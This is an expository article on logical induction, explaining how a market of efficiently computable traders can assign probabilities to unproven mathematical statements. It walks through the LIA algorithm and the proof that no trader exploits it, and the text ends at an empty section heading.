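# Logical induction as a way to track which heuristics are useful, and why real agents cannot run it

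## The problem of deciding which heuristics to trust

Reasoners with limited time cannot work out everything that follows from what they know, so they depend on rules of thumb. Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how such a reasoner can assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted. It describes how the reasoner could learn which rules of thumb to trust, by treating each rule as a bettor in a market of beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theory and an algorithm that satisfies it, but calls the algorithm impractical.

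### Heuristics and logical uncertainty

A heuristic is a quick rule for estimating an answer, and the estimate may be wrong. For example, the rule "a number below 1,000 that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide is prime" takes seconds to apply and is right about 72% of the time. It first fails at 121, which is 11 times 11. This suggests a second useful rule, "rely on the first rule completely below 121". A rule about when another rule is reliable is also a heuristic. Someone who knew only the 72% figure would trust the first rule too little on small numbers and slightly too much on large ones.

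Exact methods exist for small primes, but they quickly become impractical for other problems. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, quoted in *Bounded Rationality* (1997), argued that if exact computation is infeasible for chess, a game with 64 squares and six kinds of pieces, it will also be infeasible for nearly every problem outside games.

In cases like these, a heuristic helps with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer whose program an onlooker knows. The onlooker might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. This is not logical uncertainty, since no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. But the onlooker might instead be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and they have not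 had time to work that out. This is logical uncertainty, because the definition of π already fixes the digit and the onlooker can work it out without observing anything new.

### Why probability theory does not help

The natural tool for uncertainty is probability, and for the coin it works well. For the digit it fails, and the reason takes only a few lines. Suppose that A implies B, so that B is true whenever A is. The laws of probability then require

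Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd". If the digit is odd, B is a truth of arithmetic, so A implies B. Since A has probability 1, B must too. If the digit is even, the same argument applied to "the digit is even" gives B probability 0. Nobody who obeys the rule can assign B a probability of 50%, although that is the sensible estimate before doing the calculation.

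The argument doesn't depend on π. A reasoner whose probabilities are coherent, meaning they respect all the logical relations between statements, must already be certain of every theorem. This is called logical omniscience, a term that Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, credits to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka.

The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which says that an incoherent person will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, report the philosopher Ellery Eells's point that the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the other person does not. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can take money from anyone who prices a bet on it at 50 cents on the dollar. Read strictly, then, the argument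 faults everyone who does not know all of mathematics, so it is a poor guide to how they should reason.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967 L. J. Savage, whose own axioms had done much to establish modern decision theory, pointed out that the theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that any such allowance would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

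In the same journal issue, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested addressing the logical side of the problem by relaxing the inequality above, so that it binds a person only once they have established that A implies B. This removes the need for omniscience but, as Garrabrant and colleagues observe, leaves open what probability B should have before the proof is found. In practice, heuristics fill this gap. For example, the heuristic that about one digit of π in ten is a 7 is a good reason to give 10% probability to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7. But there are a great many heuristics, and they give conflicting probabilities.

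### The regress of deliberation

An agent that must guess will want a rule for choosing which heuristic to use. That rule will also take little computation and be fallible, since an agent that could always pick the right answer without any computation would not need heuristics. The rule is therefore another heuristic, and the agent may wonder whether to trust it. Checking it takes thought, and deciding how much to check takes more thought and presumably follows some rule as well. Savage anticipated this problem in 1954, when he considered treating calculation as an act that a person must decide on. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) quotes the passage in which he suspects that any attempt to formalize this would end in "fruitless and endless regression".

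The economist Lipman gave this regress its most careful treatment. His agent can take either $100 or a sum f(1) that depends on a hard computation. For example, f(1) could be nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent knows the definition of f but not the value of f(1), so it could also try to compute or approximate that value. It may be unsure how hard those computations are, which gives it further options, such as buying a book of algorithms or learning a new programming language, and these have uncertainties of their own.

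Lipman asked whether the process of adding options and uncertainties ever closes. Write U(O) for the agent's uncertainty about a set of options O, and D(U(O)) for all the options it has for resolving that uncertainty. What he wanted was a fixed point, a set with

O = D(U(O)),

where every way of thinking harder about the options is already among the options. He proved that one exists. Going up through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on is not enough in general, because there are procedures that use a level-1 computation first, a level-2 computation next, and so on without end, and such a procedure belongs to no finite level. Lipman had to continue the sequence past all the finite levels, into the transfinite ordinals, before it settled.

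This result answers an economist's worry that it might be incoherent to assume "the agent optimises, given the cost of optimising". It is much less useful to the agent. Lipman is clear that the modeller, not the agent, constructs the sequence, and that the proof is nonconstructive, meaning it shows that the right set of options exists without giving a way to find it. He also takes the agent's view of its options as given. The agent picks what looks best to it and may be badly wrong, so an agent with a mistaken faith in some heuristic fits the model as well as any other.

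A more practical line of work studies metareasoning, which is deciding what to think about next and for how long. *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, treats computations as actions, chosen by weighing how much each should improve the eventual decision against the time it takes. Icard works through an example in which a scientist must tell the authorities whether the roads will ice over. She can guess, run a rough simulation, attempt an exact calculation that may never finish, or first spend a smaller effort finding out whether the exact calculation can finish. On Icard's figures, the last plan is best. But those figures include a 60% chance that the exact calculation is infeasible, along with the reliability of each method. If the scientist got them from a rule of thumb, she still has to decide whether to trust that rule.

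Hacking was not troubled by the regress. In his example, a programmer may spend ten minutes with a pencil deciding to use a simulation rather than an exact solution, while the computing itself may take hours. Hacking said one can simply round off the ten minutes. Icard agrees about the programmer but asks how anyone could know that the time spent deciding is negligible in general. It is negligible in this example because there is only one level of thinking about thinking, and it takes little time.

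Icard gives another argument that the levels must stop somewhere. Three claims cannot all be true: that an agent can consult its decision theory in every situation, that consulting the theory is a form of deliberation, and that in some situations the theory recommends not deliberating. He rejects the first, which seems right. So at some point an agent has to act on a rule without first reasoning about whether to do so.

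Even a very crude rule of this kind can be worth having. Icard simulated agents that faced random decision problems, with payoffs between 0 and 100, and could draw samples from a small probabilistic model before choosing. The penalty for each sample averaged about 1.5 points. Seven of the agents always drew a fixed number of samples, and the best of them averaged 67.4 points over 100,000 runs. An eighth agent used a five-step table to choose how many samples to draw, from one when the penalty per sample was high to fifteen when it was low. It averaged 68.5 points, even though Icard deducted the penalty for a full sample each time it consulted the table. Without that deduction, it averaged 70.6.

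The gain is modest, but it shows that a rule about how long to think can give a net benefit without anyone deliberating about the rule. Icard wrote the simulation's table by hand, for problems whose general character he knew. If the table had been bad, or the problems had changed, the agent would have had no way to detect it.

### Three tests for a solution

An agent that cannot justify its topmost rule by further reasoning can still track how well its rules have worked. A method for doing this should pass three tests.

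1. It must notice a useful heuristic. If some rule within the agent's reach gives better estimates than the agent's present beliefs do, those beliefs should come to reflect the rule.
2. It must stop relying on a bad one. This includes a rule that did well for a while and then stopped, and a rule that does well only on some kinds of question.
3. It must need no unending series of levels. Whatever judges the heuristics should not require a separate judge, and then a judge of that judge.

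Hacking's rounding-off passes the third test but doesn't help with the other two, since an agent that ignores the effort of applying its top rule may also never discover that the rule is poor. Lipman's fixed point contains every level at once, but it comes with no procedure that an agent could run. Logical induction is meant to pass all three tests, and it handles the third by letting rules about rules trade in the same market as everything else.

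### The shortcut example

For example, an agent might face yes-or-no questions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each about the output of a long computation. The agent knows every program involved, so it could work out every answer given enough time. A slow background process finishes the computations one by one and reports each result long after the agent has had to estimate it.

The agent also has a shortcut that produces a guess immediately. Over the whole series, the guess is right 80% of the time. It is always right on even-numbered questions and right 60% of the time on odd-numbered ones, but the agent does not know about this split. Every answer is a fixed logical fact and nothing here is random, so the percentages describe only how often the guesses are right.

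Finding the split changes which method the agent should use. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and the agent can give up 3 points to run a computation immediately. If it knows only the 80% figure, it expects 8 points from the shortcut and 7 from the computation, so it always uses the shortcut and averages 8. An agent that knows the split uses the shortcut on even numbers, earning 10 points, and runs the computation on odd numbers, earning 7 points where the shortcut would average 6. Its overall average is 8.5. Knowing the split is therefore worth half a point per question, and an agent that uses up more than that looking for patterns would have done better not to look. But it can't tell what the pattern is worth before finding it.

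The pattern is also hard to recognise from a short record. If the shortcut were right 80% of the time on every kind of question, it would still get ten even-numbered questions in a row right about 11% of the time. An agent that tried fifty ways of dividing up the questions (multiples of three, primes, numbers ending in 7) and looked at ten questions for each should expect about five perfect runs by luck. "Trust the shortcut on even numbers" is therefore a heuristic that could easily have been wrong, and the agent has to judge it by its results, just as it judges the shortcut. A rule for how long a run to require before trusting such a pattern is also a heuristic, and the agent has to judge it the same way.

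## Writing a heuristic as a betting strategy

In logical induction, a heuristic is a strategy for betting against the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent in the shortcut example gives 80% probability to "the shortcut's guess on question 12 is right". If it has to trade at that probability, it will sell anyone, for 80 cents, a share that pays $1 if the guess is right. Someone who follows the rule "trust the shortcut on even numbers" will buy the share. If the agent stays at 80% on every question, it will lose 20 cents per share to this person on every even-numbered one. Steady losses like these are a sign that the heuristic captures a pattern the agent's probabilities don't reflect.

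### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

The bets concern sentences in a formal language that can describe numbers and computer programs. The letters φ and ψ stand for arbitrary sentences. A *pricing* P is a rule, computable by a program, that gives each sentence φ a price P(φ) between $0 and $1. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. A *market* is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂ and so on, one for each day. It records the agent's beliefs as the agent keeps thinking, and the agent must buy and sell at the listed prices.

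A pricing contains only the beliefs the agent has reached so far. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that says a long row of ones adds up to an even number. Most people could work out whether it is true by counting the ones. Until they do, their price for the sentence may be far from both $0 and $1.

The *deductive process* slowly supplies the proofs that settle the bets. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …, where Dₙ contains everything proven by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. In the shortcut example, the deductive process is the background process that finishes the long computations.

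Traders also need a way to value shares that the deductive process has not settled yet. A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it respects the logical connectives ("and", "or", "not" and so on) and makes everything in Dₙ true. A plausible world cannot make both φ and "not φ" true, but it can contain arithmetic errors that the deductive process has not yet exposed. Early on, some plausible worlds make the 87,653rd digit of π odd, some make it even, and some make it both.

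The standard is this weak so that an agent can apply it. For any finite list of sentences, a program can check whether an assignment respects the connectives and the proofs found so far, but no program can check in general whether an assignment is consistent with all of arithmetic.

### Trades and exploitation

A *trading strategy* for day n says how many shares of each sentence to buy, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. A negative number means selling. The paper writes a strategy T as

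T = c + ξ₁φ₁ + … + ξₖφₖ,

where ξ₁ is the number of shares of φ₁, and so on, and c is the cash that changes hands. The prices fix c, since buying costs money and selling brings it in.

For example, if a trader buys 3 shares of φ at $0.40 and sells 2 shares of ψ at $0.30, the net cost is 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = $0.60, so the trade is −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. Its value in a given world is the value of this expression when each true sentence is replaced with 1 and each false one with 0.

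| φ | ψ | Worth of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | $2.40 |
| true | true | $0.40 |
| false | false | −$0.60 |
| false | true | −$2.60 |

At first all four rows are plausible, so the trader could lose up to $2.60. If the deductive process then proves "if ψ then φ", the bottom row is no longer plausible and the largest possible loss falls to $0.60, even though neither φ nor ψ has been proved or disproved.

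A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, one for each day. To decide whether a trader exploits the market, add up all its trades through day n and value the total in every world that is plausible on day n. Doing this for every day gives the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, and W is any world plausible on day n }.

The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit.

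The simplest case is a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader that buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has spent at most $4.50 before then, which is the most it could lose. From day 10 onwards, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents on each day's purchase and its total profit grows without limit.

Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proven or disproven. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proven, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

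The definition also counts gains that the trader may never collect. Suppose the deductive process never refutes φ, but the price of φ drifts towards zero. A trader can buy one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It spends less than $1 in total, however many shares it buys. In a plausible world where φ is true, the value of those shares grows without limit as the trader keeps buying. This is exploitation even if no proof of φ ever arrives, so an unexploitable market cannot become certain that φ is false without a refutation.

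A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, including those that represent heuristics nobody has thought of. Finding prices that satisfy it takes a separate algorithm.

### A heuristic that gives a frequency

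Let φₙ be the sentence "the shortcut's guess on question n is right". The heuristic "the shortcut is right 80% of the time" translates most directly into buying a share of φₙ whenever it costs less than 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues add a safety margin and a limit on unsettled bets to make this strategy work.

With a margin of 10 cents, the trader buys its full amount at 70 cents or less, and steadily reduces its order as the price rises, buying nothing at 75 cents. If 80% of its shares pay out, it makes at least 5 cents per share on average.

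The trader needs this limit because shares can take a long time to settle. If it buys one share a day, it may hold hundreds before the deductive process settles the first, and in some plausible world all of them are worthless. If the delays keep growing, so does the possible loss, and the trader does not exploit the market even though its heuristic is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore let the trader hold at most one unsettled share. Once it has bought enough shares for the 80% average to hold, its worth is never much below 5 cents for each share it has bought, minus $1. After a thousand shares, that is about $49.

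Checking whether a bet has been settled also takes computation and could take too long. On day n, the trader therefore runs each check for at most n steps and treats the bet as unsettled if the check does not finish. This cutoff can make the trader buy more slowly than necessary, but never makes it exceed the limit.

Prices also affect which questions the trader buys on. Suppose they already reflect most of the difference between even and odd numbers, with φₙ at $1 on even numbers and 65 cents on odd ones. The 80% trader will buy only on odd numbers, paying 65 cents for shares worth 60 cents on average, so it loses money even though its heuristic is true over the whole series. To guarantee that prices approach a frequency, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the frequency is the same on every subsequence that an efficiently computable rule could pick out, including rules that use the prices.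 The digits of π plausibly meet this condition, but the shortcut's guesses do not.

### A heuristic that gives only a relation

Some heuristics relate the truth of one sentence to that of another without indicating whether either is true. For example, φ and "not not φ" should have the same price. Write p for the price of φ and q for the price of "not not φ". Garrabrant and colleagues' trader buys q − p shares of φ and sells q − p shares of "not not φ". If p is higher, q − p is negative and the trades reverse, so the trader always buys the sentence with the lower price.

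If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 60 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 5 cents, sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 6 cents, and keeps 1 cent. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, because φ and "not not φ" have the same truth value in each one. In general, the profit is the square of the price gap, (q − p)², with no risk. If the trader repeats this every day, its total profit is the sum of the squared gaps. In an unexploitable market that sum must be finite, so the gap has to shrink towards zero.

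This trader doesn't estimate how likely φ is, and it could make the same trade without any information about what φ means. A trader can ignore almost every sentence and bet only on the few its heuristic applies to, so even a very narrow heuristic can take part in the market.

A trader can exploit relations between computations in much the same way. Suppose that whenever one program returns an error, another program outputs 0. If "the first program returns an error on input n" costs 50 cents and "the second program outputs 0 on input n" costs 30 cents, a trader can sell the first sentence and buy the second, keeping 20 cents. If the relation holds, the trader cannot lose on the pair. But the logical connectives alone do not guarantee the relation. Until the deductive process rules out the case where the first sentence is true and the second is false, the trader loses 80 cents in some plausible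 world, so it has to limit its unsettled bets.

The double-negation trade is risk-free only because the definition of a plausible world assumes classical logic, in which φ and "not not φ" are equivalent. In intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false, "not not φ" can hold without φ, so pricing it higher than φ would not be a mistake. *Market Logic I* reports that Sam Eisenstat has privately worked out an intuitionistic version of logical induction, in which the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1. It concludes that the original theory gives no independent support for classical logic or classical probability, because the theory assumes classical logic. This seems right, but it matters little to an agent that already accepts classical logic and wants to know which heuristics to trust.

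### A heuristic about another heuristic

The heuristic "Trust the shortcut on even numbers" becomes a trader that buys φₙ on even-numbered days if the price is clearly below $1, and does nothing on odd-numbered days. One way to write this is to multiply the trader's order by a weight that is 1 on even days and 0 on odd days. Another trader can use the opposite weights and sell φₙ on odd days when the price is clearly above 60 cents.

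Suppose the market prices φₙ at 80 cents every day. This matches the overall frequency, so a trader that bets the same way on every question gains nothing on average. But the even-day trader makes 20 cents on every share it buys, and the odd-day trader makes an average of 20 cents on every share it sells. Both exploit the market if they limit their unsettled bets. To stop both from profiting, the prices have to approach $1 on even days and 60 cents on odd days.

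Weights can take any value between 0 and 1 and can depend on the prices. For example, the rule "the market is too cautious whenever it favours the shortcut" could use a weight that is 0 when φₙ costs 50 cents or less, rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from 50 to 51 cents, and stays at 1 above that. Although this heuristic is about the agent's own probabilities, it is still an ordinary trader, and its profits measure how well it works.

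A heuristic can also be a rule for how far to trust a source. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could treat the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. Once Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to believe new ones before he could prove them. In a market, a program that generates conjectures takes Ramanujan's role, and a trader can buy every conjecture it produces. If the conjectures keep turning out to be provable, their prices must rise towards $1, even if each proof takes far longer to find than the last.

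### What a trader must satisfy

The first condition a heuristic must meet to count as a trader under the criterion is efficient computability. This means a single program writes out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. On day 1,000, a limit of n³ allows a billion steps. A program that needed 2ⁿ steps, which is more than 10³⁰⁰ on day 1,000, would not qualify.

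This limit applies to computing the bet, and the answer to the question can be much harder to compute. A trader can quickly write the sentence "this program outputs 0 on input 50" even if the program would take centuries to run. This makes the framework suitable for heuristics, which are useful only when they are faster than the computation they replace.

The choice of polynomial time is partly for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues say in their 2017 summary that it is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would let in fewer traders, which would make the prices easier to compute but leave the agent unable to learn some patterns.

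The other condition is that a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a small enough change in price changes the order only slightly. In the paper, traders build their orders from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two quantities, and a form of division whose result stays bounded when the divisor is near zero.

This condition is needed because each day's prices and orders depend on each other. The formal language can describe the program that sets the prices, so it contains a sentence χ that is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. A share of χ therefore pays $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise.

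A trader could buy one share of χ when the price is below 50 cents and sell one share when it is 50 cents or above. It would trade at every price and gain at least 50 cents each time. With a new sentence of this kind every day, it could exploit any market. If the criterion allowed such traders, no logical inductor could exist.

A continuous trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling. It might buy one share at 49 cents, buy less as the price rises, stop at 50 cents, and then gradually sell more until it sells one share at 51 cents. It places no order at 50 cents, so that price is stable. Any continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one has a stable price somewhere in between, because its order must pass through zero. At exactly 50 cents χ is false, so its shares are overpriced, but a continuous trader that sells at 50 cents must also sell at prices just below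 it, where χ is true and selling loses money. In effect, traders can respond to prices with only limited precision.

This changes most heuristics very little. "Buy below 80 cents" becomes "buy below 79 cents, and taper off to nothing at 80 cents", and the taper can be as narrow as needed. *Market Logic I* describes an alternative that keeps the sharp threshold. At exactly 80 cents, the trader would allow any order between its full purchase and its full sale, including no order. A stable price then exists, but the trader cannot choose which of these orders it places at 80 cents.

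### What the translation leaves out

Much useful advice does not take the form of a bet. A mathematician may suggest trying induction or looking at a simpler case first. This advice is useful because it saves work, but it does not assign a probability to any sentence.

Some advice about how to search for proofs can be turned into sentences that a trader can bet on. For example, "try induction on φ" could become "φ has a proof by induction of under 1,000 characters". But the market would then reward the trader for correctly predicting whether a short proof exists, not for helping anyone find it sooner. The deductive process produces theorems in an order that does not depend on the prices, so even a very successful trader cannot direct the search toward more promising proofs.

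Plans have a similar problem. "Run the computation on odd-numbered questions" is good advice in the shortcut example only because of the reward for a right answer and the resources the computation uses. A trader can help estimate the probabilities used in that decision, but it earns nothing for recommending the better action. An auction in which heuristics pay for the right to choose the action rewards that kind of advice more naturally.

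Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, in an idea they describe as purely speculative, that a logical inductor might still help an agent decide what to work on. An agent interested in Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, could ask a logical inductor which other statements are likely to bear on it. The agent would then have to decide for itself how to divide its time among those statements.

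## Setting the prices and keeping each heuristic's account

To satisfy the logical induction criterion, a market has to withstand infinitely many traders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this is possible with an algorithm called LIA. LIA combines the traders into a single trader that could exploit the market if any of them could. It then sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains almost nothing.

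LIA has three main parts. Budgeter limits what a trader can lose, TradingFirm adds the limited traders together, and MarketMaker finds the prices. On day n, they work in this order:

1. LIA runs the first n programs on a fixed list, and each produces a trading strategy for the day.
2. Budgeter scales each strategy so that the trader stays within a budget.
3. TradingFirm multiplies each scaled strategy by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
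4. MarketMaker searches for prices at which this combined strategy can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.
5. The trades go through at those prices, which the traders can use from the next day on.

The traders therefore have to commit to their orders before the day's prices are set. They submit formulas such as "buy 0.8 − p shares", where p is the price that MarketMaker has yet to choose. MarketMaker needs the whole formula because it has to work out what the order would be at every price it might set.

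### Listing the traders

LIA lists the efficiently computable traders by pairing every program M with every polynomial f and, on day n, running M for at most f(n) steps. It imposes this limit itself because there is no general way to tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. If M finishes in time and outputs a valid trading strategy, the pair's trader uses it. Otherwise the trader makes no trade that day. Every pair therefore defines an efficiently computable trader, and every efficiently computable trader is on the list, paired with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

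Most entries on this list are useless, since most programs never output a valid strategy. The list also contains many duplicates, because a program that needs n² steps appears again with the limits n³, n⁴ and so on. The proof holds despite both, and it works for any order of the list. Someone who has reason to favour a particular heuristic can put it near the top, where it will have more influence on early prices.

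Trader k joins on day k, so LIA only has to handle finitely many traders on any day. Trader 1,000 therefore cannot profit from mistakes in the first 999 days of prices. But missing those days changes its total worth by only a finite amount, so if its gains would have grown without limit from day 1, they still do.

### Limiting what a trader can lose

LIA cannot simply add the traders together. Suppose one trader reliably makes 20 cents a day and another loses $1 a day. Their sum loses 80 cents a day, so it does not exploit the market, although one of its members does. Giving the bad trader a small weight would not solve this, because that trader could double its bets every day and soon outweigh the other traders.

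Budgeter solves the problem by giving a trader a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. On day n, it works out how much money the trader has left in each plausible world W. This is the budget plus the value in W of all the trader's earlier trades:

b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁).

Budgeter then compares this amount with what the trader would lose in W on today's order. If the order would lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world, Budgeter reduces the whole order until the trader can afford it in all of them. The scaling factor is

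the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of 1 / max(1, loss in W ÷ money left in W).

For example, suppose a trader with a $1 budget and no earlier trades tries to buy 4 shares of φ at 50 cents each. If φ is false, the trader would lose $2, twice its budget. Budgeter halves the order to 2 shares, so the trader can lose at most $1.

Now suppose the same trader has already earned $1 in every plausible world. It could have done this by buying one share at 50 cents, waiting for a proof that made the share worth $1, and then doing the same again. It now has $2 to lose, so Budgeter lets it buy all 4 shares.

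The budget limits a trader's possible losses, and a large purchase does not always risk a large loss. A trader might buy 10 shares of φ at 50 cents and 10 shares of "not φ" at 45 cents, for a total of $9.50. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world, so the shares are always worth $10 together. A trader with a $1 budget can therefore place this order in full.

Budgeter also has a stricter rule, based on the total value of the trader's original, unscaled orders. If this total has ever been −b dollars or less in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter blocks all the trader's later trades under that budget. In the first example, the original order for 4 shares could have lost $2, so the trader buys its 2 shares and can't trade again under that budget, even if the deductive process proves φ the next day. The same happens after any order that Budgeter reduces. The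 trader that had earned $1 also has to stop if φ could still have been false when it bought, because it risked everything it had. With slightly more than $1 in earnings, it could have continued.

This can shut out a trader whose bets turn out well, so LIA runs every trader under many budgets at once.

### Adding the traders together

No single budget would suit every trader. A good heuristic might have to risk $5 before its first bet pays off, and a $1 budget would stop it too early. TradingFirm therefore includes a separate copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which gives the following weights for the first three traders:

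| | $1 budget | $2 budget | $3 budget | All budgets together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 |
| Trader 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Trader 3 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/8 |

The weights of all the traders' copies add up to 1. Each copy can lose at most its budget, so the combined trader can lose at most the sum of each copy's budget times its weight. For trader k, this is 2⁻ᵏ × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …). The sum in brackets is 2, so the total for all traders is $2, and the combined trader never loses more than that, however badly the traders on the list bet.

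TradingFirm can compute the sum of the infinitely many copies because, on any given day, it can calculate a limit on how much each trader could have lost so far under any prices. Budgets above that limit leave the trader's orders unchanged, so TradingFirm treats all copies with those budgets as one copy with their combined weight.

### Finding the prices

The simplest case has two traders and one sentence. Suppose trader A is first on the list and trader B is second. No other trader places an order today, and both budgets are large enough to have no effect. From the last column of the table, A has a total weight of 1/2 and B has 1/4.

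A buys 0.8 − p shares of φ and B buys 0.2 − p shares, where p is the price and a negative number means a sale. A is therefore willing to buy at any price below 80 cents, and B at any price below 20 cents. The combined order is

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p.

This is zero when p = 0.6. At 60 cents, A buys 0.2 shares and B sells 0.4 shares, and after weighting, each trades 0.1 shares. If φ is true, A's weighted gain and B's weighted loss are both $0.04. If φ is false, A's weighted loss and B's weighted gain are both $0.06. The combined trader breaks even in both cases.

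Here the price is the average of 80 cents and 20 cents, with A counting twice as much as B. If A bought ten times as many shares at every price, the combined order would be zero at about 77 cents. A trader can move the price further by betting more, but it then risks more of its budget.

With one sentence, continuity guarantees a suitable price, as it did for χ in the previous section. If the trader buys at every price, MarketMaker can set the price at $1, and if it sells at every price, MarketMaker can set it at $0. This argument isn't enough for many sentences, because the trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. Changing one price to stop a trader buying φ could make it start buying ψ.

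Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by defining a rule for adjusting prices. For each sentence in the combined order, the rule is

new price = old price + number of shares ordered,

except that a result above 1 becomes 1 and a result below 0 becomes 0. They admit that adding shares to a price is odd. But the rule moves prices in a sensible direction, up if the combined trader is buying and down if it is selling.

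If there are three sentences, their prices are the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule for moving the points of a cube within the cube leaves at least one point where it is, and the same holds for any finite number of sentences. The adjustment rule is continuous because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices, so it must leave at least one set of prices unchanged.

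At those prices, the combined trader cannot make money on any sentence. If it is buying φ, the price must already be $1, since otherwise the rule would raise it, and a share is never worth more than $1. If it is selling φ, the price must already be $0, so it receives nothing for a share on which it may owe $1. Otherwise it is not trading φ. The whole trade is therefore worth zero or less in every world.

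The trader from the previous section that bets on φ and "not not φ" shows how the rule works. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of "not not φ". The trader buys q − p shares of φ and sells the same number of "not not φ", so the new price of φ is p + (q − p) = q and the new price of "not not φ" is q − (q − p) = p. The rule swaps the two prices, so it leaves them unchanged when they are equal, whether at 30 cents or 80 cents. The orders of other traders determine which level MarketMaker can use.

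This example also shows why applying the rule repeatedly may not find suitable prices. Starting at 50 and 60 cents, the prices would swap back and forth forever. Brouwer's theorem proves that suitable prices exist but gives no method for finding them. The exact prices may also be irrational, in which case no program could write them out in full. For example, a trader that buys 0.5 − p² shares stops buying at a price of √0.5, or about 70.7 cents.

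MarketMaker therefore accepts approximate prices, at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Gains vary continuously with prices, so some rational prices near the exact solution must meet this limit. MarketMaker tries the possible lists of rational prices one at a time, calculating the value of the combined trade for every way of making the traded sentences true or false. It uses the first list that keeps the gain within the limit in every case, and gives all other sentences a price of zero. The search always ends, but it can take an extremely long time.

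In the example with A and B, any price from about 19 to 95 cents would pass on day 2, when the allowance is 25 cents. On day 10 the allowance is about a tenth of a cent, so with the same orders the price would have to be between about 59.7 and 60.2 cents. Early prices can therefore be very rough. A price of zero on an early day may only mean that no trader has bet on the sentence yet.

The allowances are 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which add up to less than $1 over any number of days. In any world, the combined trader's holdings are worth the sum of the values of its daily trades, so it never gains more than $1 in total.

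### Why no trader can exploit the market

For the rest of the proof, suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices. It is on the list, say as number k, and its gains still grow without limit if it starts trading on day k. Because it exploits the market, its possible losses are limited, so for some whole number b its holdings are always worth more than −b dollars in every plausible world. Budgeter never changes the orders of the copy with budget b, so that copy makes the same unlimited gains.

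The combined trader receives 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ of those gains. All the other copies together lose at most $2. If G is the value of the successful copy's holdings in some plausible world, the combined trader's holdings in that world are worth at least

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × G − 2.

As G grows without limit, so does this amount, however small the weight is. But MarketMaker keeps the combined trader's gains below $1. This is a contradiction, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

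The argument also limits how much a single trader can gain. Since 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × G − 2 must be less than 1, G must be less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. If trader 10 never falls as low as −$2, it can gain at most $12,288 from the day it joins. For trader 100, the limit is more than 10³¹ dollars. The criterion requires only that these limits be finite, but the second is far too large to be useful for judging how good the prices are in practice.

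### How a heuristic gains and loses influence

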